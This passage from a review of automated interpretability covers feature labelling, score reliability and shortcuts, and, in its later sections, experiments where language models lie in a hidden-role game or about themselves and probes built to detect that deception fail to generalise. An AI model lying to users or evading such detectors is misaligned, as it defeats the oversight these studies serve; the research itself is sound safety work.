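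A label based only on a feature's top examples can be too narrow. For one feature, the model saw the top examples and described a buffer, something that separates or protects, as in chemistry or computing. When given the wider sample, it described buffers, zones and cushions, but also "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. Detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. A person who read only the top examples would probably have written the first label too, since nothing in those passages suggests Buffy.

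The wider sample can also make a label worse. When the model saw only the top examples of another feature, it wrote that the feature fires on descriptions of food, often leftovers, and this label scored 0.89 on detection. When it saw the random sample, it wrote a vague sentence about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. The weaker firings apparently obscured a pattern that was clear in the strongest examples.

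Switching entirely from strong examples to random ones would therefore replace one kind of mistake with another. A labeller could instead write a first label from the strong examples, then revise it against a random sample and note the activation level at which the label stops fitting. Paulo and colleagues did not test this method.

### Whether a model can replace a human judge

The comparisons so far mostly used models to score the labels, which was a clear weakness in 2023. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a summary of the work by Bills and colleagues, notes that larger models simulated neurons better but still fell short of human performance, as judged by people.

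Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well labels described the active words in particular passages. Across 81 labels and 700 passages, the ratings had a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the labels, of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The order was therefore broadly similar under all three automated scores and the human ratings. With 81 labels, the 95% confidence interval for fuzzing is roughly 0.55 to 0.79, so the test doesn't establish that fuzzing is closest to human judgement.

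*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with a newer model, GPT-5-mini. Three annotators each labelled 30 features from Google's Gemma 2 2B after reading 15 examples of each. They then used their own labels to predict which of 15 new texts would activate each feature, making 450 predictions per annotator. GPT-5-mini did the same prediction task using model-written labels. The annotators' predictions matched the model's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between the human and model scores for each feature averaged only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

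Both numbers can be true because nearly all the scores were high. A feature's score is the share of its 15 predictions that were right, and GPT-5-mini averaged about 0.92 on the two types of SAE in this test. If most features score 13, 14 or 15 out of 15, one different prediction can change a feature's rank. The following invented results for 30 features show the same pattern.

| Number of features | Model's correct predictions | Annotator's correct predictions |
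|---|---|---|
| 7 | 13 | 13 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 6 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 | 14 | 13 |
| 7 | 15 | 15 |

The annotator and the model differ on one prediction for each of 12 features, so they agree on 438 of 450 predictions (97.3%). The correlation between their scores is only 0.73, but the same 12 differences would hardly have lowered it if the 30 features' scores had ranged from very low to perfect.

The 97.3% agreement is well above chance. Jin and colleagues print only one set of test texts, for a feature about round shapes, and six of its 15 texts (40%) contain the word "round" or "circular". Two people who each said "yes" to 40% of texts at random would agree on 52% of them, which would make kappa about 0.94. GPT-5-mini is therefore a good substitute for a person in judging whether a particular text fits, at least for features as clear as these, but it is a less certain one for ranking features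 that all score well.

*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) also found close agreement. People and GPT-4o scored 100 features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their examples were. The scores were identical for 91 features, one point apart for seven and two points apart for two. The paper doesn't report a correction for chance agreement or how many people took part. If people and the model each gave a score of 5 to 55% of features, 4 to 35% and 3 to 10%, they would match by chance 43.5% of the time, and kappa would be about 0.84.

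People and GPT-4o also sorted the features into four types, such as single words and broader concepts. People put 42% of features in the concept group and GPT-4o put 38% there. The differences for the other types were similarly small. These totals don't show whether they put the same features in each group. In both tasks, people and GPT-4o used the same instructions and judged features by their top examples, so the results don't cover weaker activations.

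### Three experts and 16,384 features

When one model writes a label and another scores it, a person may never look at the feature. DECODE, a system built by Kim and colleagues, shows an expert 20 passages from across the activation range, then labels from three language models, and the expert judges whether the labels fit. If they don't, the expert decides whether the models missed a pattern or the passages have none. Kim and colleagues intended users to look for a pattern before reading the labels, but one of their three experts read the labels first.

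Each expert spent about two hours on an SAE with 16,384 features and gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 of them. A classifier trained on each expert's answers supplied the remaining verdicts.

| Verdict | Expert P1 | Expert P2 | Expert P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels fit | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| The passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| The labels miss a pattern in spelling or wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
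| The labels miss a pattern in topic or tone | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three experts found that about half of the features were well labelled, and they attributed most failures to features without a clear pattern rather than to badly written labels. Their estimates of how often the models missed a pattern in spelling or wording differed by a factor of 17.

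The verdicts on individual features are less reliable than the totals suggest. When two experts judged the same features, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. These values are rough, because the published counts imply that each pair shared only 16 to 25 features. The experts differed mainly in how readily they decided that a feature had no pattern. DECODE also steered them towards difficult cases, so they might have agreed more on ordinary features.

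To estimate accuracy, an author of the study spent about eight hours judging the 233 features that at least one expert had classified, with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with those answers by an F1 score averaged over the five categories, so that rare categories counted as much as common ones. The experts' own judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifiers' extensions of them only 0.23 to 0.29. The author's answers aren't an independent standard, since the author used the same interface and consulted the model's reasons. But the classifiers clearly reproduced their experts' judgements poorly on these features, so the totals in the table are estimates at best.

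The experts were much better than automated scores at spotting features without a pattern. A baseline that used only the scores identified 10% of them and wrongly classed 58% as well labelled, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. But the baseline correctly accepted 84% of the well-labelled features, compared with 55% to 75% for the experts. A stricter cut-off would have made the baseline reject more bad labels, but also more good ones. For a safety audit that relies on a few features, the experts' tendency to reject good labels is probably less harmful than the baseline's tendency to accept bad ones.

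### Shared errors and separate ones

Comparing a person's predictions with a model's can't reveal the errors they share, but the study by Jin and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how many there are. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini's average score of 0.92 means it got about 36 of 450 predictions wrong. An annotator who differed from it on only 12 predictions would have made at least 24 of the same errors. Some of these may have been unavoidable, because features sometimes fail to fire on text that fits their other examples perfectly.

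People and language models would probably both miss "Buffy", since that error depends on which passages the labeller reads, and both would probably also write labels that are too broad. One of Kim and colleagues' experts found a feature that fires on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates a second feature. The labels looked accurate until the expert compared the two features. A person and a model would also both struggle with features that are clear only from the words they promote, such as one that Paulo and colleagues found for words about reputation.

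Other errors occur mainly in machine-written labels, and some of them come from the model's instructions. Paulo and colleagues required the explainer to end every answer with a label, while human raters in many studies could call a feature uninterpretable. When the examples have nothing in common, a model that must give a label often writes a long, vague list of grammatical categories. Researchers could let the model decline to label such features. Choosing labels by their scores adds another risk. Choi and colleagues warn that a scorer trained on machine labels may learn associations that people can't follow, and then give higher scores to labels that are less useful to a human reader.

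People also have weaknesses as labelers. They write fewer candidate labels than models do, differ in strictness, and can fixate on a suggested word. One expert in Kim and colleagues' study said that patterns in spelling were easier to overlook than patterns in meaning. Models seem to overlook spelling too. For the neuron that fires on "ab", three of the five machine labels described technical terms or stability and didn't mention letters. A person and a model could therefore both prefer a label about meaning to a correct one about spelling.

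Comparing a feature's human and machine labels is an easy way to find errors that appear in only one of them, since a disagreement shows that the feature needs another look. Errors that both labels share tend to appear only when someone tries the label on other text. People using Transluce's labels found that neurons labelled "bible" were active on text unrelated to the Bible. MAIA, the image-labelling agent, runs its own experiments before choosing a label, but its labels still did poorly in the tests by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues. Trying new inputs helps only if they include cases where the label is wrong. One of Kim and colleagues' experts wanted to type in such cases and see whether the feature fired, but DECODE has no box for this.

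## How stable automated explanation scores are

A language model usually gives a label nearly the same score when the label is reworded and the test passages stay the same. But when researchers draw new passages, a single feature's score can change so much that the list of best-labelled features is almost entirely different. Human raters also vary, because they get tired, differ in strictness and interpret the same passages differently. Nobody appears to have tested them with the same changes, so it is still unclear whether people or models score more consistently.

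### Changing one choice at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured how far automated scores depend on choices that have little to do with the features. They used SAEs trained on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times as large. Google's Gemini Flash wrote a label for each feature from up to ten passages, then scored it. Each experiment covered between about 160 and 270 features and changed one thing:

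- **Corpus.** The passages came from the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), general web pages, Wikipedia or computer code.
- **Draw.** The software picked ten passages at random from a feature's 100 strongest, and Gemini wrote and scored a new label. The researchers did this five times.
- **Explainer.** GPT-4o-mini wrote the label instead of Gemini Flash.
- **Wording.** Gemini paraphrased each label three times and scored all four versions on the same passages.

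The researchers used simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth score called purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each passage expresses the labelled concept. The score is high if the passages that express it also have the strongest activations.

The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for each change. An ICC of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and an ICC of zero or slightly below means the scores contain no detectable lasting differences between features. Each cell gives the Pythia value first, then the Apertus value.

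| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Paraphrasing a label hardly changed its simulation or detection score, which suggests that the scores depend on the label's meaning. Gemini both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so it may have produced wordings that it tends to score alike. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICCs were still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

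Fuzzing scores were unreliable no matter which factor was changed, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against using fuzzing alone. Their version of the test may be part of the reason. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, and guessing would score 0.5. The labels in the study by Paulo and colleagues had median fuzzing scores of about 0.75. If a scorer barely beats guessing, most of the differences between its scores will be noise.

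### The same label on new passages

A score may reasonably change when new passages lead the explainer to write a different label, but simulation scores can also vary when the labels are similar. All five labels for Pythia's feature 2208 described equations and algebraic expressions, and four began with the same words. Its simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the passages used for scoring.

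Their published averages suggest that part of the noise has a more specific cause.

| Draw | Average simulation score, Pythia | Average simulation score, Apertus | Feature 2208 (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.251 |
| Second | 0.273 | 0.205 | 0.729 |
| Third | 0.522 | 0.459 | 0.498 |
| Fourth | 0.081 | 0.085 | −0.008 |
| Fifth | −0.124 | −0.128 | −0.177 |

The average score over 239 Pythia features changed by more than 0.6 from draw to draw. It would have changed by only about 0.02 if each feature's passages varied independently. The averages for two unrelated models also rose and fell together. Something common to all the features in a draw must have shifted their scores. The software may have used the same random seed for every feature, and so picked or ordered the passages in the same way.

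A shift like this lowers the ICC even if the features stay in the same order, but removing it would not have made the scores reliable. A calculation from the published averages and spreads suggests that the simulation ICC would rise only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

These results may not apply to every kind of simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues describe a test in which a model predicts each token's activation, but with the prompt they print, the model would give one number per passage. A score based on hundreds of tokens could be more stable.

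### Why the average stays still while the ranking changes

Individual detection scores were unstable even though their average was stable. Across the five draws, the average stayed between 0.611 and 0.629 for Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 for Apertus, so a researcher who saw only the averages would reasonably think the test was dependable.

A detection score in this study is normally based on 20 passages, half of which activate the feature. If the scorer classifies one passage differently, the score moves by 0.05, which is roughly the standard deviation of scores across features. One passage can therefore move a feature from the middle of the ranking to near the top. These errors mostly cancel when researchers average over 239 features, leaving an error in the average of about 0.05/√239, or 0.003.

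Most of an unusually high score is therefore luck. Suppose a Pythia feature scores 0.72 when the average is 0.62. With an ICC of 0.18, its expected score on a new draw is

0.62 + 0.18 × (0.72 − 0.62) = 0.638

so it would probably keep less than a fifth of its lead.

To measure the effect on rankings, van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from different draws. They divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one, then divided the result by its value for two random lists. They call this ratio "lift". A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would.

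For Pythia, the lift was 0.8 for simulation and 2.1 for detection. Even at a lift of 2.1, two top-ten lists shared fewer than one feature on average. When only the wording of the labels changed, about nine of the ten features with the highest detection scores stayed on the list. Detection scores have so few possible values that ties are common, so some of the change in the lists between draws may depend on how the software breaks ties.

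Other tests also use few passages per feature. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, scores each label on 14 passages: two of the feature's strongest, two chosen with a preference for strong activations, and ten chosen at random. If the feature fires on none of the random ten, a scorer that always answers "no" is right on 71% of the passages. If a scorer is right 85% of the time, its result for one feature has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. Its average over 1,000 features has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

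Automated explanation scores may be precise enough to compare two SAEs, provided both are tested the same way. Van der Ben and colleagues tested three types of SAE and found that the type accounted for at most 3% of the variation they analysed, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15%. They warn that differences between the scores in two papers may come from the papers' methods rather than their SAEs. This is less of a concern within one paper, because a shift that affects both SAEs equally doesn't change which one scores higher.

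### When a new corpus should change the score

A low ICC is clearly a fault when the only change is which ten passages are drawn from the same 100, because that choice is arbitrary. When the corpus changes, a low ICC may instead reflect a real difference in how the feature behaves, such as between Wikipedia articles and computer code. A feature that fires on medical terms might rarely fire in a corpus with few of them. Of the 258 Pythia features that fired at least once in the sample from the Pile, only 215 fired in the sample from Wikipedia.

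One Pythia feature had labels about bacteria and infections in three of the corpora, and about computer viruses in the code corpus. Its simulation scores stayed between 0.69 and 0.88. The feature may well respond to viruses and infections in general, which no single corpus would fully show.

Such differences don't explain all the instability. The Pile and the collection of web pages both contain a wide range of general text, but the features with the highest simulation scores on each overlapped less than chance would predict. Van der Ben and colleagues reasonably attribute this to sampling noise.

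The score can also stay similar when the label changes completely. Gemini's label for one Apertus feature was different in each corpus. It described headings and titles in the Pile, physical properties on web pages, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia, and assembly language in code. All four labels had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. A researcher who used only one corpus would have had a respectable score without knowing about the other three labels, much like a rater who read BERT's neuron 221 in only one corpus.

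### Changing the judge

Van der Ben and colleagues used Gemini Flash as their only scorer, so they couldn't measure how much the scores depend on the choice of model. Jin and colleagues rescored their labels with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini, and the two models' scores correlated above 0.81 for every method they tested.

Liu and colleagues come closest to comparing human and automated judges. They asked GPT-5.6-Sol to rescore interpretations of 250 features that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already judged, without showing it the earlier answers. For 80.4% of the interpretations, the two models agreed on whether to pass the explanation of how the feature's input relates to its output. The two human researchers described earlier agreed on 92.5% of their decisions about whether to pass such explanations.

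This seems to favour people, but they judged only 40 features, which were chosen to cover a wide range of quality. A fair comparison would have two people and two models judge the same interpretations.

### A stability check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat their scoring several times, changing only the draw, before relying on the scores. They advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. None of the four scores in their study would pass both tests for draws on either model. They also recommend that every paper report its corpus, its method of choosing passages, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels, and at least one measure of stability.

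Checking that the labels are similar takes less work, but it doesn't show whether their scores agree. The five labels for feature 2208 are all versions of one label, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that their scores disagreed.

Researchers can also average over several draws, and the formula used earlier for averaging raters gives the number needed. To reach a reliability of 0.75, detection would need about 14 draws for Pythia and 40 for Apertus. That is a lot of scoring for millions of features but reasonable for the few dozen in a diagram. Averaging would make the score more precise but would not correct any fault in the test itself.

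### High scores without reading the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a fault in fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia. Each test asked a language model about the marked words in 25 passages, 20 where the feature fired and five where it was silent. Chen examined 1,001 runs for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small.

The way the software prepares the passages can give away the answer:

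1. When a feature fires on a passage, the software finds the token with the strongest activation and cuts out a window of 17 tokens around it. In 91.3% of these windows, the strongest token is in the centre, at position nine.
2. The software marks every token with at least 30% of the window's highest activation, which almost always includes the ninth token.
3. A passage on which the feature is silent has no strongest token, so the software marks tokens at random positions. It restarts the random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks fall in the same places and almost never on the ninth token.

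A rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on passages where the feature fires and passages where it is silent, so guessing gives 0.5. A second rule, based only on the number of marks, scored 0.969 because the software puts an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the feature is silent and only 1.9 on passages where it fires.

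The score of 0.979 depends on a reconstruction of which tokens the software marked, because Neuronpedia stores the passages and the models' answers but not the marks. Chen worked out the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks on silent passages were instead spread uniformly at random, about 21% of these passages (3.6/17) would have a mark on the ninth token. The rule would wrongly accept them, and its score would fall to 0.880. This is still above the models' average, but the rule would beat them in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is not a statistically significant majority. The rule that counts marks would be unaffected because it doesn't use their positions.

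Newer software has removed some of these cues and introduced others. EleutherAI's current version doesn't centre passages by default, but it always marks the 25th of 32 tokens when the feature is inactive. A rule that checks only this position scored 0.978 on passages Chen built with the software. Chen also noticed that the software shows the explainer 10 of the 50 passages it later uses to test the label, so the test partly measures how well the label fits examples the explainer has already seen.

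OpenAI's simulation data contains a different shortcut. The files for each neuron list its five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts the same activity for every token in those five, and none anywhere else, had an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. The comparison does show that a simulation score can be fairly high without any skill at picking out the right token. Chen proves that predictions that are constant within each passage can score at most η, where

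η² = variation between passages' average activations / total variation in activation

If 8% of the variation is between passages, a scorer that uses only how active the neuron is in each passage can score up to √0.08, or about 0.28. The average η for the 400 neurons was 0.288.

### Whether the shortcut changes any conclusions

The language models can't have used the shortcut consistently, because they scored well below the rule. For the first 50 features, Chen looked at passages where the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer, and the models answered most of them correctly. But there were only 16 such passages for each model, too few to rule out some use of the shortcut.

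Chen also tested whether the cue changes which features score best. A scorer called Jev judged 49 features on Neuronpedia's stored passages and on new passages cut at random positions, so that the strongest token could be anywhere. The scores on the stored passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the scores on the new passages, and 0.51 with the scores of a rule based on the central position. By the criteria Chen wrote down before running the test, it did not show that the cue reorders features.

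This result is reassuring, but it comes from only one scorer and 49 features. When Chen tried the criteria on artificial rankings, they detected a problem only when the cue made up more than about half of the mixture, so they could have missed a smaller reshuffling.

Jev's average score fell from 0.48 on the stored passages to 0.33 on the new ones. The missing cue may explain some of this drop, but the new passages were also longer, and a larger share of them came from random text.

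Jev is a commercial product whose developer has not disclosed its design or training data. Chen reports no affiliation with the company and calls Jev "not a recommended scorer", but uses it to show that a scorer can use labels when the position cue is gone. On the new passages, Jev scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can inspect, scored 0.194 and 0.019 in the same test, so the argument doesn't depend on Jev. On OpenAI's neurons, two open models of the same type as Jev did no better with the right labels than with shuffled ones.

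Chen trained a small network on the stored passages to predict where features fire. It scored 0.526 on new features when it had their labels, and 0.438 when it was trained without any labels. This is the most worrying result for automated scoring, because someone who saw only the first score would probably have credited the labels with most of it.

Chen recommends that researchers report every automated score with the best score they can get without the label. They could also shuffle the labels and check that the score drops sharply. To remove the cue in fuzzing, researchers would use the same pattern of marks on passages where the feature doesn't fire as on passages where it does. Chen proves that rules based only on the marks would then do no better than chance, but didn't build this version of the test. People who judge cropped and marked passages could use the same cues, so their scores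 need a baseline too.

### Steady scores and useful features

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is whether they measure the right thing. The ninth-token rule would give the same answers every time anyone ran it, so it is perfectly reliable, but it contains no information about whether a label is right. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only reliability. They regard it as a precondition for validity, because noise hides any relation between a score and whatever it is supposed to predict:

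observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second)

If detection scores have a reliability of 0.18, their expected correlation with a perfectly measured outcome is at most √0.18, or about 0.42.

Averages over many features are much more reliable, but an average that counts every feature equally can overstate how much of the model's activity the labels explain. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found that the features that contribute the largest share of an SAE's total activation are systematically less interpretable than the rest. In a typical SAE with thousands of features, the ten that fire most often supply about 8% of the activation on any input.

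One practical test of validity is whether SAEs with higher scores are more useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this for steering, which adds a feature's direction to a model's activations while it writes, to push the text towards a concept. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and calculated each SAE's average label score using the method from *SAEBench*. A language model then judged whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

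SAEs with higher label scores tended to be somewhat better for steering. Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put pairs in the same order, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). With few ties, the SAE with the higher label score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest among the SAEs with the fewest features active at once, where tau was 0.54, and disappeared among those with the most.

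Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence about its next word, which greatly improved steering. The label scores did not predict which SAEs improved most (tau −0.069, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The researchers conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering features. The result doesn't establish this, because they compared label scores with each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. An SAE that steers badly at first has more room for a large percentage gain, so SAEs with better labels could still steer better after selection without showing larger gains. The researchers also compared whole SAEs, so the study can't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a poorly labelled one in the same SAE.

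Labels can also be correct despite a weak relation with steering, since Liu and colleagues found that what makes a feature fire often differs from what it does to the output. A researcher who wants to steer a model should therefore measure a feature's effect on the output directly. For Gemma 2 2B, selecting features by their effect on the next word raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, out of a maximum of 2.

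## What wrong labels do to safety conclusions

Someone who steers a model towards a topic can check whether the steering worked by reading the output. But safety researchers often want to know something the output doesn't reveal, such as whether a model is lying or has noticed that a scenario is a test. If they rely on a feature's label for the answer, they will misjudge the model when the label is wrong.

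### What a deception feature can show

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, and 1% of them are deceptive. A feature labeled "deception" fires on half of the deceptive answers and on 2% of the honest ones.

| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Honest answers | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 248 | 9,752 | 10,000 |

When the feature fires, the probability of deception rises from 1% to about 20% (50/248). The feature would therefore be very useful for finding lies, since reading those 248 answers would turn up 50, compared with two or three in a random 248. But when it doesn't fire, the probability falls only to about 0.5% (50/9,752), so it would be little help in showing that a particular answer was honest.

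The label in this example has a precision of 50% and a recall of 20%. Suppose instead that a rater chose it after reading passages about fraud, and that the feature fires on only 5% of the model's lies. The label would then be far too broad, and anyone who trusted it would be reassured for no reason if the feature didn't fire, because the probability of deception would fall only from 1% to 0.97%. A label that is too narrow causes false alarms. If the feature also responded to crime and warfare, and so fired on 10% of honest answers, the probability of deception would rise to only 4.8% when it fired.

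Testing more answers doesn't necessarily make silence more informative. If the feature missed each lie independently half of the time, it would stay silent through 20 lies about once in a million tries. But a feature that doesn't respond to one kind of lie will miss all 20. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the feature responds to the kind of lie under test, and a 20% chance that it never does. A researcher who thinks it equally likely that the model is lying throughout or honest throughout, and who never sees the feature fire, should still put the probability of lying at

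(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 0.17

however many answers the test includes. (This ignores false alarms.) Only better evidence about the label can lower that figure.

### Ten labels in one explanation

An explanation of how a model reached an answer usually involves several features. Suppose the explanation relies on ten labels, each with an 80% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and on average two are wrong. For a 90% chance that all ten are right, each label would need about a 99% chance of being right.

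The errors probably aren't independent, since one language model often writes all the labels from the same kind of examples. If the ten labels were always right or wrong together, the chance that all ten were right would be 80%. So knowing that each label is right 80% of the time isn't enough to determine how reliable the whole account is.

Some wrong labels also do no harm. If a model's answer depends on a feature for Texas and a feature for capital cities, it hardly matters that a third feature labeled "commas in lists" really responds to semicolons. When a conclusion depends on only three of the ten labels, and each is right 80% of the time, all three are right 51% of the time. A researcher can find which features matter most by removing them one at a time, then test their labels on new text. Keeping only the features with the best automated scores would be a poor substitute because those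 rankings change so much from draw to draw.

### The Secret Agenda experiment

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for labelled deception features in models that were plainly lying. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden factions. Each model read an invented transcript of five rounds and the start of a sixth. It played the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president, and two other players had just demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The model was told that lying was against the rules but that nobody would enforce this. All 38 models lied at least once, though some played only two games, and Grok 3 lied in only two of ten.

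The researchers looked inside a model with Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They searched the machine-written feature labels for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "manipulation". The features labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate in most of the examples of lying. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

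They then tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from the company Goodfire. This version of the game had snails and slugs instead of political parties. The researchers turned more than 100 hand-picked features down to the minimum or up to the maximum, including many with labels about deception, and the model kept claiming to be a snail. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool worked for at least some topics.

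There were three exceptions. Turning down three features together occasionally prevented the lie but left the text barely coherent. Turning up "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", a feature nobody searching for "honesty" would have picked, produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

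DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that either the labels are inadequate or strategic deception comes from computations spread over many features. The experiment shows that searching for the word "deception" is a poor way to build a lie detector, but it is much weaker evidence about why this method fails.

The steering results are particularly hard to interpret. If turning a feature down means setting its activation to zero, turning down an inactive feature changes nothing. The researchers found inactive features in Gemma but don't report which Llama features were active during the lies, so many of the failed attempts may have changed nothing relevant. Turning a deception feature up couldn't produce a visible effect either, because the model was already lying.

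The secrecy feature fired, but it may still not be a useful detector. Every player in the game has a secret role, so the feature might fire just as reliably when a player tells the truth. Testing it on honest speeches from the same game would show whether it does, and would give the false-alarm rate needed for the earlier calculation.

### Why the features may have been silent

The label may be wrong. A feature whose top examples are passages about betrayal may respond to text on that subject, whoever writes it, and a player who says "I am a Liberal" is not writing about betrayal. "Text about deception" would then be a better label than "deception". This problem is clearest in another part of the experiment, which tested the Gemma features on examples of a simulated stockbroker hiding insider trading. GPT-4 had written those lies in earlier research, so Gemma was reading another model's lies,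 and there is no reason to expect a feature for Gemma's own dishonesty to fire on them.

The SAE could also cause the problem. The training penalty that makes an "algebra" feature fire instead of a "mathematics" one might also produce features for "false claims about money" and "false claims about identity" but none for false claims in general. A label search for false claims could miss both features if their labels mentioned only money and identity.

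The researchers may also have looked in the wrong layer, or no single feature may cover all deception at any layer. The game, too, may have been unusual. The prompt told models to play "ruthlessly to win", and a bluff in a party game may have little in common with fraud. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction encouraged competitive behaviour and that their findings may not apply to other kinds of deception.

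Researchers could separate some of these explanations with a few hundred texts. If a silent feature fires on news stories about fraud, its label needs changing. If the feature fires when the same model lies to a customer but not when the model bluffs in a game, the label is too broad. If no feature separates lies from honest answers but the layer's full activations do, the SAE has lost information that distinguishes them.

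### Detectors trained on known lies

Researchers can avoid feature labels by training a detector to tell honest answers from deceptive ones. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, did this for Google's Gemma 2 27B. They trained the same kinds of detector on the model's ordinary activations and on 131,072 SAE features from the same layer. They used training examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the detectors on four other kinds of lie.

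The table gives results for the simplest detector, a weighted sum of activations. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. For the last two columns, the researchers trained detectors on half of each test set and tested them on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Ordinary activations | SAE features | Trained on the same kind of lie: ordinary | Trained on the same kind of lie: SAE |
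|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to convince the user of something false about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Hiding that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The SAE features did about as well as the ordinary activations, so the SAE in this model doesn't seem to have discarded much information about lying. This makes lost information a less likely explanation for the features that didn't activate in the Secret Agenda experiment, although the SAE there was smaller.

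Both detectors failed on most new kinds of lie, even though no label was involved. On the last kind they did worse than chance, tending to rate honest answers as more suspicious than lies. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a plain fabrication in roughly the opposite way to a denial made for safety reasons. They also point to the differences between their artificial training examples and the test questions. For example, a model that denies having dangerous knowledge may sound like one that honestly declines to help, and a detector trained on other lies could confuse the two.

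The last two columns show that the activations contained information about each kind of lie, which a detector trained on that kind could use. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because those detectors used activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. But the results make it hard to believe that there is a single deception feature that only needs the right label.

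The best layer also depended on the kind of lie. In Mistral Small 3.1, moving the simplest detector from a fifth of the way through the model to two-thirds raised its score from 0.76 to 0.84 on the model's lies about itself, but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on wrong answers in a harmful context. A team that chose its layer using the first kind of lie would have made its detector useless for the second. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths and ran no significance tests, so small differences in their results mean little, but the drop on wrong answers is large.

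Even the detector with the table's best result on a new kind of lie would make a poor alarm. At its default setting, the SAE detector caught 86% of the lies about the model itself. Since its overall score was only 0.67, it must also have flagged at least 22% of honest answers (1 − 0.67/0.86). If 1% of answers were lies, at most about 4% of the answers it flagged would be lies.

### Features chosen by outcome

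Detectors trained on known cases also have a labelling problem, because researchers still have to work out what the detector responds to. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They compared average feature activations when it made the trade with those when it refused, and plots of the activations showed two fairly distinct groups.

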